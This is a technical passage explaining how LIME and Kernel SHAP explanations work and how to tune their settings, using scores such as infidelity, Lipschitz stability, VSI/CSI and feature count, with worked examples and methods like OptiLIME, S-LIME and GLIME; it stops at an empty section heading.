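# Tuning explanation methods for correctness, stability and compactness

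## What LIME and Kernel SHAP compute, and how their explanations are scored

A post-hoc explainer explains a trained machine-learning model without changing it. LIME and Kernel SHAP are two well-known examples. Each takes one prediction at a time and returns an attribution, a list of numbers showing how much each input feature mattered to that prediction. Both methods feed the model altered copies of the input, record the outputs, and fit a simple linear formula to the results, without looking inside the model. The user must first choose several settings (hyperparameters), such as the number of altered copies, and two reasonable choices can produce different explanations of the same prediction. Tuning an explainer means choosing these settings so that its explanations do well on the properties the user cares about.

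*Why Should I Choose You?* (Cugny, Aligon and colleagues, 2022) illustrates typical requirements for an explanation with a physician who uses a neural network to predict, from ten physiological measurements, how a patient's diabetes will progress. In rare cases, the physician wants to know which measurements led to the prediction. The stakes are high, so the explanation has to be correct, meaning that it reflects what the model really does. Blood measurements are noisy, so the explanation should also be stable, meaning that a slightly different reading doesn't change it much. And the physician has no time for features that barely matter, so the explanation should be compact.

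### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It rests on the hope that a model too complicated to describe as a whole is still roughly linear in the neighbourhood of one input. LIME fits a linear model there, the surrogate, and the surrogate's coefficients are the attribution. The procedure goes like this:

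1. LIME makes $N$ altered copies of the input. For text it deletes random words, and for images it greys out random patches. For tables of numbers it draws new values for the columns.
2. It runs the original model $f$ on every copy and records the outputs.
3. It weights each copy $z$ by its closeness to the input $x$, using $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. A copy at distance $\sigma$ gets a weight of 0.37, and a copy at distance $2\sigma$ gets 0.02.
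4. It picks $K$ features with the lasso, a form of regression whose penalty pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero. As the penalty loosens, features enter the regression, and LIME stops at $K$ of them.
5. It fits the surrogate $g$ on those $K$ features by weighted least squares, which minimises $\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-g(z))^2$.

Ribeiro and colleagues define a LIME explanation as the surrogate $g$ that minimises the sum of its error and a complexity term $\Omega(g)$. For text and images, they set $\Omega$ to infinity when the surrogate has more than $K$ non-zero weights. In practice, LIME therefore fits the surrogate as closely as it can within a hard limit on length, rather than trading accuracy against simplicity as the formula suggests.

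The copies in step 1 are random, so a second run on the same patient can give different coefficients. The fit in step 5 can also be bad, because the model may not be close to linear at the scale the kernel width sets. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) calls this fit adherence and measures it by $R^2$, which is one minus the surrogate's squared error divided by the total variation in the model's outputs. An $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect fit, and an $R^2$ of 0 means the surrogate does no better than a constant.

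### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed Kernel SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Like LIME, it fits a linear surrogate to altered copies of the input, but it weights the copies so that the surrogate's coefficients are Shapley values. In cooperative game theory, Shapley values divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. Here the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output.

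A coalition $S$ is a set of features that keep the explained input's values. The other features count as absent. Most models cannot accept missing values, so Kernel SHAP fills them in from background data, a set of reference inputs that the user supplies. It copies in the absent features' values from each reference input in turn, runs the model, and averages the outputs to get the coalition's value, $v(S)$. This procedure treats the features as independent of one another, so it can give the model combinations that no real patient has, such as one patient's blood pressure with another patient's age and weight.

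The Shapley value of feature $i$ is a weighted average of what the feature adds to every coalition $S$ that lacks it, with $M$ features in all:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Adding the features one at a time in every possible order, and averaging how much each one changes the output, gives the same number. Suppose a model outputs 1 when features $a$ and $b$ are both present and 0 otherwise. If $a$ is added first, it contributes 0 and $b$ then contributes 1. The opposite order swaps these contributions, so each feature averages 0.5.

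Computing this directly is slow: ten features already make $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ coalitions, and thirty make over a billion. Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted linear regression on the coalitions gives the same answer, provided that each coalition has the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

These Shapley kernel weights are largest for coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full, and they don't depend on distance as LIME's weights do. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, while a coalition of five has a weight of about 0.0014. When there are too many coalitions to evaluate, Kernel SHAP runs the regression on a sample of them, so the result is an estimate.

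The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite and the regression must match those two points exactly. This gives the constraint $\phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i = f(x)$, where $\phi_0$, the baseline, is the average output over the background data. The attributions therefore sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. LIME has no such constraint, so its coefficients need not sum to any particular value.

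Among linear explanations of this type, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once: the attributions sum correctly, absent features get zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Lundberg and Lee count this as an argument for their weights over LIME's, which they describe as heuristic. The proof holds for a given way of treating absent features. It does not help with choosing the background data or establish whether a physician wants this kind of number.

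### The settings

| Method | Setting | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Number of samples | How many altered copies the surrogate learns from |
| LIME | Kernel width | How fast a copy's weight falls with distance |
| LIME | Number of features | The length of the explanation |
| LIME | Feature selection | How LIME picks those features (lasso, forward selection, or none) |
| LIME | Discretisation | Whether numerical features enter as values or as ranges |
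| LIME | Random seed | Which random copies LIME draws |
| Kernel SHAP | Background data | What "absent" means, and hence the baseline |
| Kernel SHAP | Number of samples | How many coalitions the regression uses |
| Kernel SHAP | L1 regularisation | Whether a lasso step drops features, and how many |
| Kernel SHAP | Link function | The scale on which the attributions add up, such as log-odds |

Most users probably leave these settings at their defaults. Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, a hosted copy of LIME's source code, sets the default kernel width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, which is about 2.4 for the physician's ten measurements. DIANNA, a library that wraps LIME, draws 5,000 samples by default. For Kernel SHAP, Seldon's documentation page *KernelSHAP* gives a default of $2M + 2^{11}$ coalitions, or 2,068 for ten features, and encourages users to experiment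 to find a balance between accuracy and running time. To do so, users need a way to tell better explanations from worse ones.

### Names for the properties, and two kinds of stability

Looking at an explanation reveals little about whether it is correct. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out that when an explanation is surprising, a person cannot tell with confidence whether the explainer failed or the model really relies on something odd. An explanation that looks sensible can also be wrong about the model. Researchers have therefore proposed many scores that a computer can calculate without human judges. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics of 362 publications into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use.

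*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta et al., 2022) is the source of the most common vocabulary. It reviews 361 conference papers and identifies twelve properties of a good explanation, called the "Co-12". Correctness, also called fidelity or faithfulness, is how accurately the explanation reflects the model. It is separate from coherence, which is how well the explanation agrees with what people already believe. A physician's agreement with an explanation is therefore evidence only of its coherence. Compactness is the explanation's size.

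Stability, in everyday use, covers two of the twelve. Nauta and colleagues use the word consistency for the demand that identical inputs get identical explanations, and continuity for the demand that similar inputs get similar ones. Their consistency also includes a requirement about different models that behave identically, so the narrower word repeatability is better for the part that matters in tuning: run the explainer twice on the same patient and get the same result. (Lundberg and Lee use "consistency" for something else again, their condition on features that come to contribute more.)

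A method can be repeatable without being continuous. Fixing LIME's random seed makes it repeatable, since every run draws the same copies, but two patients whose blood readings differ in the second decimal may still get quite different explanations. Kernel SHAP has no randomness when it evaluates every coalition, but its attributions still change with the input. Drawing more samples reduces the variation between runs, but it can't remove differences that arise because the model's own behaviour changes sharply from one patient to the next.

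### Three formulas

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed infidelity as a measure of correctness. Take a random change $I$ and subtract it from the input. The attribution $\phi$ implies a prediction of how far the output will drop: multiply each feature's change by its attribution and add up. Infidelity is the average squared gap between that prediction and the drop that occurs:

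$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top\phi - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Lower infidelity is better. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is incomplete until someone specifies what kind of change $I$ is. It could be a little noise, the removal of a random set of features, or a jump all the way to a reference input. Each choice defines a different measure of infidelity, and Yeh and colleagues proved that different choices make different explanations optimal. If $I$ is a tiny change to one feature at a time, the best attribution is the model's gradient, its slope in each feature. If $I$ removes random subsets of features with a particular distribution, the best attribution, multiplied by the input, is the vector of Shapley values.

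For continuity, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, borrowed the Lipschitz constant from calculus. Write $e(x)$ for the explanation of input $x$. The local Lipschitz ratio is the largest change in the explanation, per unit of change in the input, that occurs within a small distance $\epsilon$ of $x$:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}$$

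Lower values are again better, though Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal and use the ratio only to compare methods. They had enough computing time for only 40 evaluations per point when searching for the maximum for LIME and SHAP, so they may well have missed the worst neighbour. For categorical data, where small changes to the input make no sense, they take the maximum over nearby examples in the dataset instead. In their two-dimensional demonstration, both methods gave stable explanations for a linear classifier and quite unstable ones for a small neural network. On images of handwritten digits, noise that hardly moved the model's predicted probability changed LIME's explanations dramatically.

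When the explainer is random, the ratio mixes continuity with repeatability. Suppose two inputs are 0.01 apart, and LIME's explanations for them differ by 0.1 from sampling noise alone. The ratio is then 10, even if the underlying explanation does not change.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not. For debugging, it probably shouldn't be, since an engineer wants to see every quirk of the model, including the unstable ones. For someone who wants to understand the disease as well as the model, they argue that explanations should concentrate on what the model uses consistently, and may need to be more stable than the model itself. Maximizing continuity alone is useless in either case because, as Yeh and colleagues note, the least sensitive explanation possible is a constant, which gives the same numbers for every patient.

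Settings affect continuity. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the Lipschitz constant of C-LIME, a version of LIME that samples from a continuous distribution with spread $\sigma$, is at most the model's largest gradient divided by $2\sigma$. Halving the spread therefore doubles the bound. The bound describes the worst case, and actual explanations can be much steadier.

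The usual score for compactness is the number of features in the explanation. Cugny and colleagues credit this metric to a 2021 paper by Rosenfeld, but Ribeiro and colleagues had already counted non-zero weights in 2016. A count treats a feature with 1 per cent of the total attribution the same as one with 90 per cent. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) instead uses entropy, which is zero when one feature has all the attribution and largest when the features share it equally.

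### An example with two right answers

The example model $f = 4a + 3b + c$ is simple enough to check by hand. All three features are 0 in the baseline and 0.5 for the patient, so the model predicts 0 for the baseline and 4 for the patient.

A LIME-style surrogate, fitted to the raw values with no limit on features, recovers the slopes $(4, 3, 1)$ for every patient, because the model is linear and its slopes are the same everywhere. Kernel SHAP returns contributions instead. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, each contribution is the slope times the feature's distance from its average. The exact Shapley values here are therefore $(2, 1.5, 0.5)$, which sum to 4, as the constraint requires.

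(The split between the methods is less clean in practice. When LIME switches features on and off, as it does for text and images, an exact fit to this model would also return $(2, 1.5, 0.5)$. Gaudel and colleagues describe LIME's output for linear models as a scaled version of the gradient, with a scale that depends on the input and the settings.)

Now score both. Let $I$ be independent noise on each feature with mean zero and variance $s^2$. The slopes predict every change in output perfectly, so their infidelity is 0. The contributions are half the slopes, so they predict half of each change, and the average squared error is

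$$0.25 \times (4^2 + 3^2 + 1^2)\,s^2 = 6.5\,s^2$$

The slopes are the same for every patient, so their Lipschitz ratio is 0. The contributions vary between patients and change fastest along $a$, where a one-unit change in the input moves the attribution by 4 units, so their ratio is 4. Both explanations list three features. Overall, the slopes score better on two of these metrics and tie on the third.

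But the contributions are correct. They measure how much of the difference between this patient's prediction and the baseline comes from each measurement, while the slopes measure the effect of changing a measurement by one unit. The two differ by more than scale. If a patient's value of $a$ equals the baseline, the contribution of $a$ is zero but its slope is still 4. A physician needs contributions to explain why this patient's prediction is so high, and slopes to judge how much an error in a blood test matters.

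The ranking reverses if each feature instead has an independent one-in-two chance of returning to its baseline value, and the sum of the removed features' attributions is compared with the drop in output. The contributions match every drop exactly and score 0. The slopes give twice the actual drop each time, for an average squared error of 5.625. Bhatt and colleagues measure correctness in a third way, by the correlation between the same two quantities over feature sets of a fixed size. Both explanations get a perfect 1 on this measure because the slopes are double the contributions.

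Yeh and colleagues distinguish attributions that measure sensitivity from attributions that directly give the change in output, and write that the two kinds "should be compared separately". This distinction is easy to forget because both kinds are lists of numbers, and software can apply the same formula to either. Cugny and colleagues, for instance, score LIME and Kernel SHAP side by side with an infidelity measure based on random noise around the input.

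Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that the problem goes beyond slopes and contributions. They compare infidelity with two measures from work on text. Sufficiency is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the model is given only the selected features, and a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness is the fall when the model is given everything except those features, and a large fall is good. For any two of the three measures, there is a model and an input for which the measures rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure is not a neutral technical step and has to be justified by the use: who will read the explanation, for what purpose, and under which rules. That seems right, and it means that a tuner who minimises infidelity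 has already made a judgement about what the physician needs, perhaps without noticing.

### Choosing when the properties conflict

A user who has chosen slopes and noise-based infidelity still has to decide how many features the explanation should include. Dropping $c$ leaves $(4, 3, 0)$, which has an infidelity of $s^2$ because it misses only the changes due to $c$. Dropping more features raises the infidelity further.

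| Explanation | Infidelity | Lipschitz ratio | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 1) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| (4, 3, 0) | $s^2$ | 0 | 2 |
| (4, 0, 0) | $10s^2$ | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0) | $26s^2$ | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1.5, 0.5) | $6.5s^2$ | 4 | 3 |

An option is non-dominated if no other option is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. The bottom row is dominated because $(4, 3, 0)$ is better on all three scores. The other four rows are non-dominated and form the table's Pareto front. The properties conflict only along the front, where improving one means worsening another. Away from the front, at least one property can be improved without worsening the others. Yeh and colleagues found something similar in experiments, where averaging an explanation moderately over nearby inputs improved both its sensitivity and its infidelity in most cases.

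Dominance is only as reliable as the scores it is based on. Here the dominated row is the exact Shapley explanation, which is the one a physician asking about this patient's prediction would want.

Choosing one explanation from a front requires deciding how much one property is worth in terms of another. One way is to multiply each score by a chosen weight, add the results, and take the explanation with the best total. For the explanations in the table, suppose each feature shown adds a penalty of $\lambda s^2$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The full explanation has the best total when $\lambda$ is below 1, the two-feature one between 1 and 9, the one-feature one between 9 and 16, and the empty one above 16. The weights are hard to set because the scores have different units. Infidelity is in squared units of output and depends on the size of the noise, so the contributions'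 infidelity of $6.5s^2$ is 6.5 when $s$ is 1 and 0.065 when $s$ is 0.1. The feature count doesn't change with the noise. The scores therefore need a common scale before the weights mean much, and the choice of scale also affects which explanation is chosen.

Weighted sums also cannot select some non-dominated options. Suppose three options have losses of $(0, 1)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.6)$ on two properties. All three are non-dominated, and many people would prefer the balanced one, but no choice of weights selects it. Its total is always 0.6 times the sum of the weights, while the better of the two extremes totals at most half that sum.

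Setting a threshold on one property avoids the need for an exchange rate between properties. If the physician allows at most two features, the tuner minimises infidelity among the explanations within that limit, which gives $(4, 3, 0)$. LIME's limit $K$ works like this. A threshold is easy to state and defend, and it can reach the balanced option that a weighted sum misses, for example by allowing a loss of at most 0.7 on one property and minimising the other. But it doesn't show the physician how much a slightly looser limit would reduce infidelity. With a limit of one feature instead of two, infidelity rises from $s^2$ to $10s^2$, and the physician sees only the one-feature result.

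The remaining way is to compute the front and let the person who will use the explanation choose from it. The physician can see that adding the second feature helps a great deal and adding the third helps very little, and can choose without setting weights. This takes more of the physician's time, which was already scarce, and the front needs some pruning before anyone sees it. The front in the table includes $(0, 0, 0)$, an explanation with no features, which no other row dominates because nothing is shorter.

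## LIME's kernel width: fit against repeatability

Changing LIME's kernel width can change the explanation completely. Gaudel and colleagues used LIME on a wine dataset to explain one prediction of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. With a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero. Increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features.

*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) proposed an early automatic way to choose the kernel width. The user sets a target for adherence, which is the surrogate's $R^2$ on the weighted samples, and OptiLIME looks for the widest kernel that still reaches it. This threshold method relies on the claim that widening the kernel makes LIME's explanations fit the model less closely but makes them more repeatable. Later work has revised that claim, and much of the conflict seems to come from how LIME draws its samples.

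### Why a wider kernel might fit worse and repeat better

By Taylor's theorem, a smooth curve is nearly a straight line close to a point, and the gap between the two grows with distance. A wider kernel gives more weight to distant samples, so the surrogate should fit worse.

The argument about repeatability comes from ordinary regression, where the standard error of a slope is roughly

$$\frac{\text{typical residual}}{\text{spread of the inputs}\times\sqrt{\text{number of samples}}}$$

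A narrow kernel gives weight only to samples that are close together. When samples are this close, small residuals (the gaps between the samples' outputs and the fitted line) can tilt the line a lot. Visani and colleagues therefore expect a narrow kernel to make the slopes vary more from run to run.

### VSI and CSI

Testing this requires a measure of repeatability. Visani, Bagli and colleagues had already proposed two in *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020). Both start from several LIME runs on the same input and compare every pair of runs.

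The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures how consistently the runs pick the same features. If each run shows $p$ features, the score for a pair of runs is the number of features they share divided by $p$, and VSI is the average over all pairs, expressed as a percentage. For example, two runs that show four features each and share three score 75 percent. If each run picked its $p$ features at random from $P$, VSI would average $100\,p/P$ percent, so that is the baseline for judging a score.

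The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures how consistently a feature gets the same coefficient across runs. For every run that includes the feature, a regression formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval around its coefficient. The feature's score is the share of interval pairs that overlap, and CSI is the average of these scores across features, expressed as a percentage.

Visani and colleagues demonstrated the indices on a model of loan default, built from records of 56,311 Italian loan applicants. They ran LIME ten times for one applicant and showed seven of the 20 features each time, so a VSI of 35 would be no better than chance. With one choice of settings, the applicant's credit score and lack of missed payments mattered most in every run. With a bad choice of kernel width and ridge penalty, each run gave a different explanation for the same applicant. *TrustyAI Explainability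 Toolkit* (2021) later used both indices to test its own version of LIME.

Visani and colleagues acknowledge that high scores don't make an explanation correct, because LIME can give consistent explanations across runs and still fit the model poorly. OptiLIME therefore adds the requirement on $R^2$.

### The folded objective

OptiLIME turns the search for a width into a search for a maximum. For a width $w$ and a target $T$, it scores the width by

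$$l(w) = \begin{cases} R^2(w) & \text{if } R^2(w) \le T \\ 2T - R^2(w) & \text{if } R^2(w) > T \end{cases}$$

OptiLIME scores a kernel width by its $R^2$ up to a target. Above the target, the score falls by as much as $R^2$ rises, so it peaks where $R^2$ equals the target. With a target of 0.9, an $R^2$ of 0.8 scores 0.8 and an $R^2$ of 0.97 scores 0.83. OptiLIME finds the peak by Bayesian optimisation, which models past scores to decide which width to try next and suits noisy scores, such as those from LIME's random samples.

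The objective contains no measure of repeatability. It can maximise repeatability only if widening the kernel steadily lowers $R^2$ and raises repeatability. If $R^2$ rises and falls as the kernel widens, several widths can give the target $R^2$, and the objective gives the narrow ones the same top score as the wide ones.

Visani and colleagues checked the two curves on a toy problem with one feature. They generated 100 points from $y = x\sin x + 10$ for $x$ between 0 and 10, kept 20 at random, and fitted a degree-five polynomial as the model to explain. As they widened the kernel, $R^2$ fell and CSI rose. They repeated this for every point in the dataset and fitted logistic curves, which can only rise or only fall, to the results. The fitted curves all fell for $R^2$ and rose for CSI, with mean absolute errors averaging 0.005 and 0.026 respectively, on scales from 0 to 1.

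For one reference point, they then ran the search with a target of 0.9, using 20 random trials and 40 guided ones. It settled on a width near 0.3, although CSI still varied noticeably between trials around that value. (Their kernel divides the squared distance by the width and not by its square, so 0.3 corresponds to $\sigma \approx 0.55$ in the usual LIME formula.)

$R^2$ does not always fall steadily as the kernel widens. It did not for the two wines that Gaudel and colleagues plotted, where the surrogate never accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variation in the model's output. A target of 0.9 would be out of reach there, so the folded objective would equal $R^2$ and the search would return the best-fitting width regardless of repeatability. Even a smooth model can break the pattern. At the bottom of a symmetric valley, such as $f = x^2$ at $x = 0$, the best straight line is flat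 at every kernel width, so $R^2$ is always 0.

### Two patients from NHANES I

For a test on medical data, Visani and colleagues used NHANES I, a health survey with 79 features on 14,407 people. Their gradient-boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees, predicted the risk of death over twenty years. They set the target to 0.9 and showed the explanations for two people chosen at random.

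In the explanation for a 65-year-old, one more year of age adds 3.56 points to the predicted risk, compared with 0.79 points for a 49-year-old. The explanation for the younger person used a narrower kernel and had lower stability scores, which Visani and colleagues attribute to the model probably being less linear there. A user who finds the scores too low can rerun the search with a lower target for $R^2$, but the surrogate then averages over a larger part of the model and is less specific to the patient. The searches used 10 random and 30 guided trials each and took 123 and 147 seconds on a laptop.

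This shows that the method runs on a realistic problem and gives plausible answers, but two people are too few to show how often OptiLIME beats the default width. The theory also doesn't suit this model well, because Taylor's theorem requires a smooth function and a sum of decision trees is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps.

### The case against the ridge penalty

Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME's last step as plain weighted least squares, but by default LIME fits a ridge regression, which adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the squared error, with $\lambda = 1$. Such a penalty normally keeps a regression from fitting noise in the data. Visani and colleagues point out that LIME's data have no noise. Each sample's output comes straight from the model, so every sample lies exactly on the surface that LIME approximates.

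When the kernel is narrow, the ridge penalty shrinks the slope too much. With one feature, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares slope by $S/(S+\lambda)$, where $S$ is the sum over the samples of the weight times the squared input. With $\lambda = 1$, the slope loses 1 per cent if $S$ is 99. If narrowing the kernel reduces $S$ to 1, the slope is halved, and at $S = 0.1$ only 9 per cent of it is left. In the toy problem, removing the penalty gave a visibly better line and a higher $R^2$, especially at small widths.

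*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) found the same effect on images. On average, LIME greys out half of an image's patches in each copy. With 20 patches, a width of 0.25 and Euclidean distance, a copy with one grey patch has a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and a copy with ten has about $10^{-70}$. The squared error almost vanishes from the sum, leaving mostly the penalty, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero.

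However, when Tan and colleagues removed the penalty for 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, the explanations became only slightly more repeatable. Visani and colleagues are right that the penalty biases the explanation, but the larger problem is that a narrow kernel gives the data so little weight that the regression has no well-determined answer.

### Does narrowing the kernel really hurt repeatability?

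LIME's residuals come from the model's curvature, which matters less in a smaller neighbourhood, so they shrink as the neighbourhood does. The argument about repeatability assumes that they stay the same size. That is reasonable for residuals that come from noise, but LIME has no noise, which is also the argument against the ridge penalty. The calculation below is this reference's own and allows the residuals to shrink.

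Suppose the model is smooth and has $d$ numerical features, LIME draws $n$ samples across the whole input space, and the kernel gives real weight to samples within a distance of about $h$. Then:

- the residuals scale as $h^2$, the size of the first term that a straight line leaves out;
- the spread of the inputs scales as $h$;
- the number of samples that count scales as $nh^d$, because the volume of the neighbourhood scales as $h^d$.

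Putting these into the formula for the standard error gives

$$\frac{h^2}{h\sqrt{n h^d}} = \frac{h^{1-d/2}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With one feature, the error is proportional to $\sqrt{h}$, so narrowing the kernel makes the slope more repeatable. With two features, narrowing has no effect on repeatability. With more than two, it makes the slope less repeatable, because the neighbourhood loses samples faster than the residuals shrink.

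If the model has a jump within the neighbourhood, however, the residuals stay about as large as the jump no matter how small $h$ becomes, and the error scales as $h^{-1-d/2}/\sqrt{n}$. Narrowing the kernel then increases the error for any number of features. The table shows the effect of halving $h$.

| Features | Slope error, smooth model | Samples needed to undo the change | Slope error, jump nearby |
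|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 0.7 | × 0.5 | × 2.8 |
| 2 | × 1 | × 1 | × 4 |
| 3 | × 1.4 | × 2 | × 5.7 |
| 10 | × 16 | × 256 | × 64 |
| 20 | × 512 | × 262,144 | × 2,048 |

(The slope across a jump also doubles when $h$ halves, so the error relative to the slope grows by half the figure in the last column.)

By this reasoning, narrowing the kernel should have made the toy model's slopes more repeatable, since the model is a smooth polynomial with one feature, but CSI fell. This may be partly because the $h^2$ rule only holds while the neighbourhood is small compared with the bends in the curve. Once the kernel covers whole bends, the residuals stop growing, and widening it further can make the slope more repeatable.

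If the software follows the published formula, the way CSI is calculated may explain the rest of its fall as the kernel width $h$ shrinks. The formula estimates the size of the residuals by dividing the sum of their weighted squares by the number of all samples, including the many whose weight is nearly zero. The estimate is therefore too small, and the confidence intervals scale as $h/\sqrt{n}$ whatever the number of features. In one dimension, halving $h$ cuts the real variation between runs by a factor of 1.4 but cuts the intervals in half. More pairs of intervals then fail to overlap, so CSI falls even though the slopes have become more repeatable.

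Even with correct intervals, CSI would not measure how much the coefficients vary. The intervals would widen as the variation grew, so the 95 per cent intervals from two runs would overlap about 99.4 per cent of the time, and CSI would be high, whether the coefficients varied a lot or a little. A low CSI shows that the runs differ by more than the formula predicts. The standard deviation of each coefficient over repeated runs would be a simpler and more informative check.

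### The width depends on the distance and the number of features

The effect of a kernel width depends on the distance measure used with it. Barrera-Vicent, Paluzo-Hidalgo and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2023), in *The metric-aware kernel-width choice for LIME*, consider the version of LIME that turns each feature into a 0 or a 1. With $n$ features, two inputs can be at most $\sqrt{n}$ apart in Euclidean distance, so LIME's default width of $0.75\sqrt{n}$ is 75 per cent of the maximum. In Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences across features, the maximum is $n$, so the matching width is $0.75n$.

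They compared the options on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features and a random forest:

| Distance | Width | Mean CSI |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | $0.75\sqrt{n}$ | 99.39 |
| Manhattan | $0.75\sqrt{n}$ | 9.48 |
| Manhattan | $0.75n$ | 99.35 |

The middle row is so bad because Manhattan distance with the Euclidean default width gives nearly all of the samples almost no weight in the regression. A sample that differs from the explained input in 15 of the 30 features has a weight of 0.41 with the Euclidean default, about 0.000002 with Manhattan distance and the same width, and 0.64 with Manhattan distance and the matching width. When each distance has its own width, the two also rank the features almost identically. A feature's position differs by 0.19 places on average, compared with 8.69 with the unadjusted width. The two good CSI values are very close to 99.4, the figure that correct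 intervals would give regardless of how much the coefficients vary.

LIME's default width localises the explanation only weakly. Because the width grows with $\sqrt{n}$, a sample that differs in half of the features has a weight of 0.41 whatever the value of $n$, and one that differs in every feature still has a weight of 0.17. For 0/1 features, then, every sample has a non-negligible weight in the fit. This probably makes the explanation more repeatable, but also makes it describe the model's average behaviour more than its behaviour near one patient.

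Having many features also causes trouble for numerical inputs, because the nearest sample is then almost as far away as the farthest and the kernel cannot distinguish between them. When Visani and colleagues applied LIME to a loan model with 100 features, it gave low and nearly equal coefficients to almost all of them. They advise reducing the number of features before training the model. Showing fewer features in the explanation doesn't help, because LIME computes distances before it selects features.

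### Drawing more samples

The simplest response to sampling noise is to leave the width alone and draw more samples. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, automated the decision of how many. (Their S stands for "stabilized". Gaudel and colleagues use the same name for a different method, where it stands for "smoothed".)

At each step, LIME's lasso adds the feature most correlated with the surrogate's residuals. If two features are nearly tied, a new set of samples can reverse their order. Stabilized LIME tests whether the gap between the top two correlations is large enough for the order to hold in a new set of samples. If it isn't, the method estimates how many samples would be enough and starts again with that many. The number needed grows with the square of the ratio between the required test statistic and the observed one, so a statistic half as large as required calls for four times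 as many samples.

Zhou and colleagues measured repeatability by the Jaccard index, the number of features that two runs share divided by the number that appear in either. On one breast cancer case with a random forest, ordinary LIME with 1,000 samples averaged 0.59 for the top five features over 20 runs. Stabilized LIME, with up to 10,000 samples, averaged 0.85, and its top four features were the same in every run. A harder test gave LIME 600 features, drawn from the 24 hours of hospital records that a neural network used to predict sepsis. Stabilized LIME, with up to 100,000 samples, raised the index for the top five features from 0.26 to 1.0 for one patient and from 0.18 to 0.78 for another.

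Zhou and colleagues object that OptiLIME picks a suitable width but does not improve repeatability at any given width. The objection is fair, and the search also takes extra computation, with 40 trials for each NHANES patient. Running all 40 at one fixed width would have supplied 40 times as many samples and cut the variation between runs by a factor of about six. But stabilized LIME makes only the choice of features more repeatable and does not improve the fit. Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear surrogate with a few features may not suit a model as complex as their sepsis network. Stabilized LIME also can't settle an exact tie between two features, so it needs an upper limit on the number of samples.

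### Drawing samples in the right place

LIME draws samples everywhere and then gives most of them almost no weight. Drawing them inside the neighbourhood in the first place changes the scaling calculation. All $n$ samples now count, instead of $nh^d$, and the error of the slope becomes

$$\frac{h^2}{h\sqrt{n}} = \frac{h}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For a smooth model with any number of features, a narrower neighbourhood now improves both fit and repeatability, so there is no longer a trade-off between them for OptiLIME to manage.

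Experiments support this. The smoothed version of LIME by Gaudel and colleagues replaces the kernel with samples drawn close to the input. With each method at its best width, the average $R^2$ rose from 0.72 to 0.97 for a small neural network on diabetes data and from 0.42 to 1.00 for a logistic regression on criminal-justice data. Decision trees gained nothing, as expected, because a tree's output is constant near most inputs. A very local explanation therefore gives slopes of zero, which are correct but useless. Gaudel and colleagues suggest a wider neighbourhood or a rule-based explanation for such models. They left the effect on repeatability to future work.

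Tan and colleagues measured repeatability on ImageNet photographs. At a kernel width of 0.25, the top 20 patches from two LIME runs had a Jaccard index of only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 samples. Two versions of GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples. One adds Gaussian noise to the input. The other, GLIME-Binomial, greys out patches as LIME does but uses the kernel weights to set how likely it is to sample each altered copy, so its explanations converge to LIME's as the number of samples grows.

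The result for GLIME-Binomial needs some caution, because an explainer can be repeatable without being informative. According to its published formula, at a width of 0.25 each patch has about a one in nine million chance of going grey. Nearly all of the 400 copies would then be identical to the original image, and a regression on identical copies gives the same answer every time because they contain no information about which patches matter. At a width of 0.5, the chance is about 2 per cent and the problem mostly goes away. The Gaussian version doesn't have this problem.

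### Adding prior knowledge

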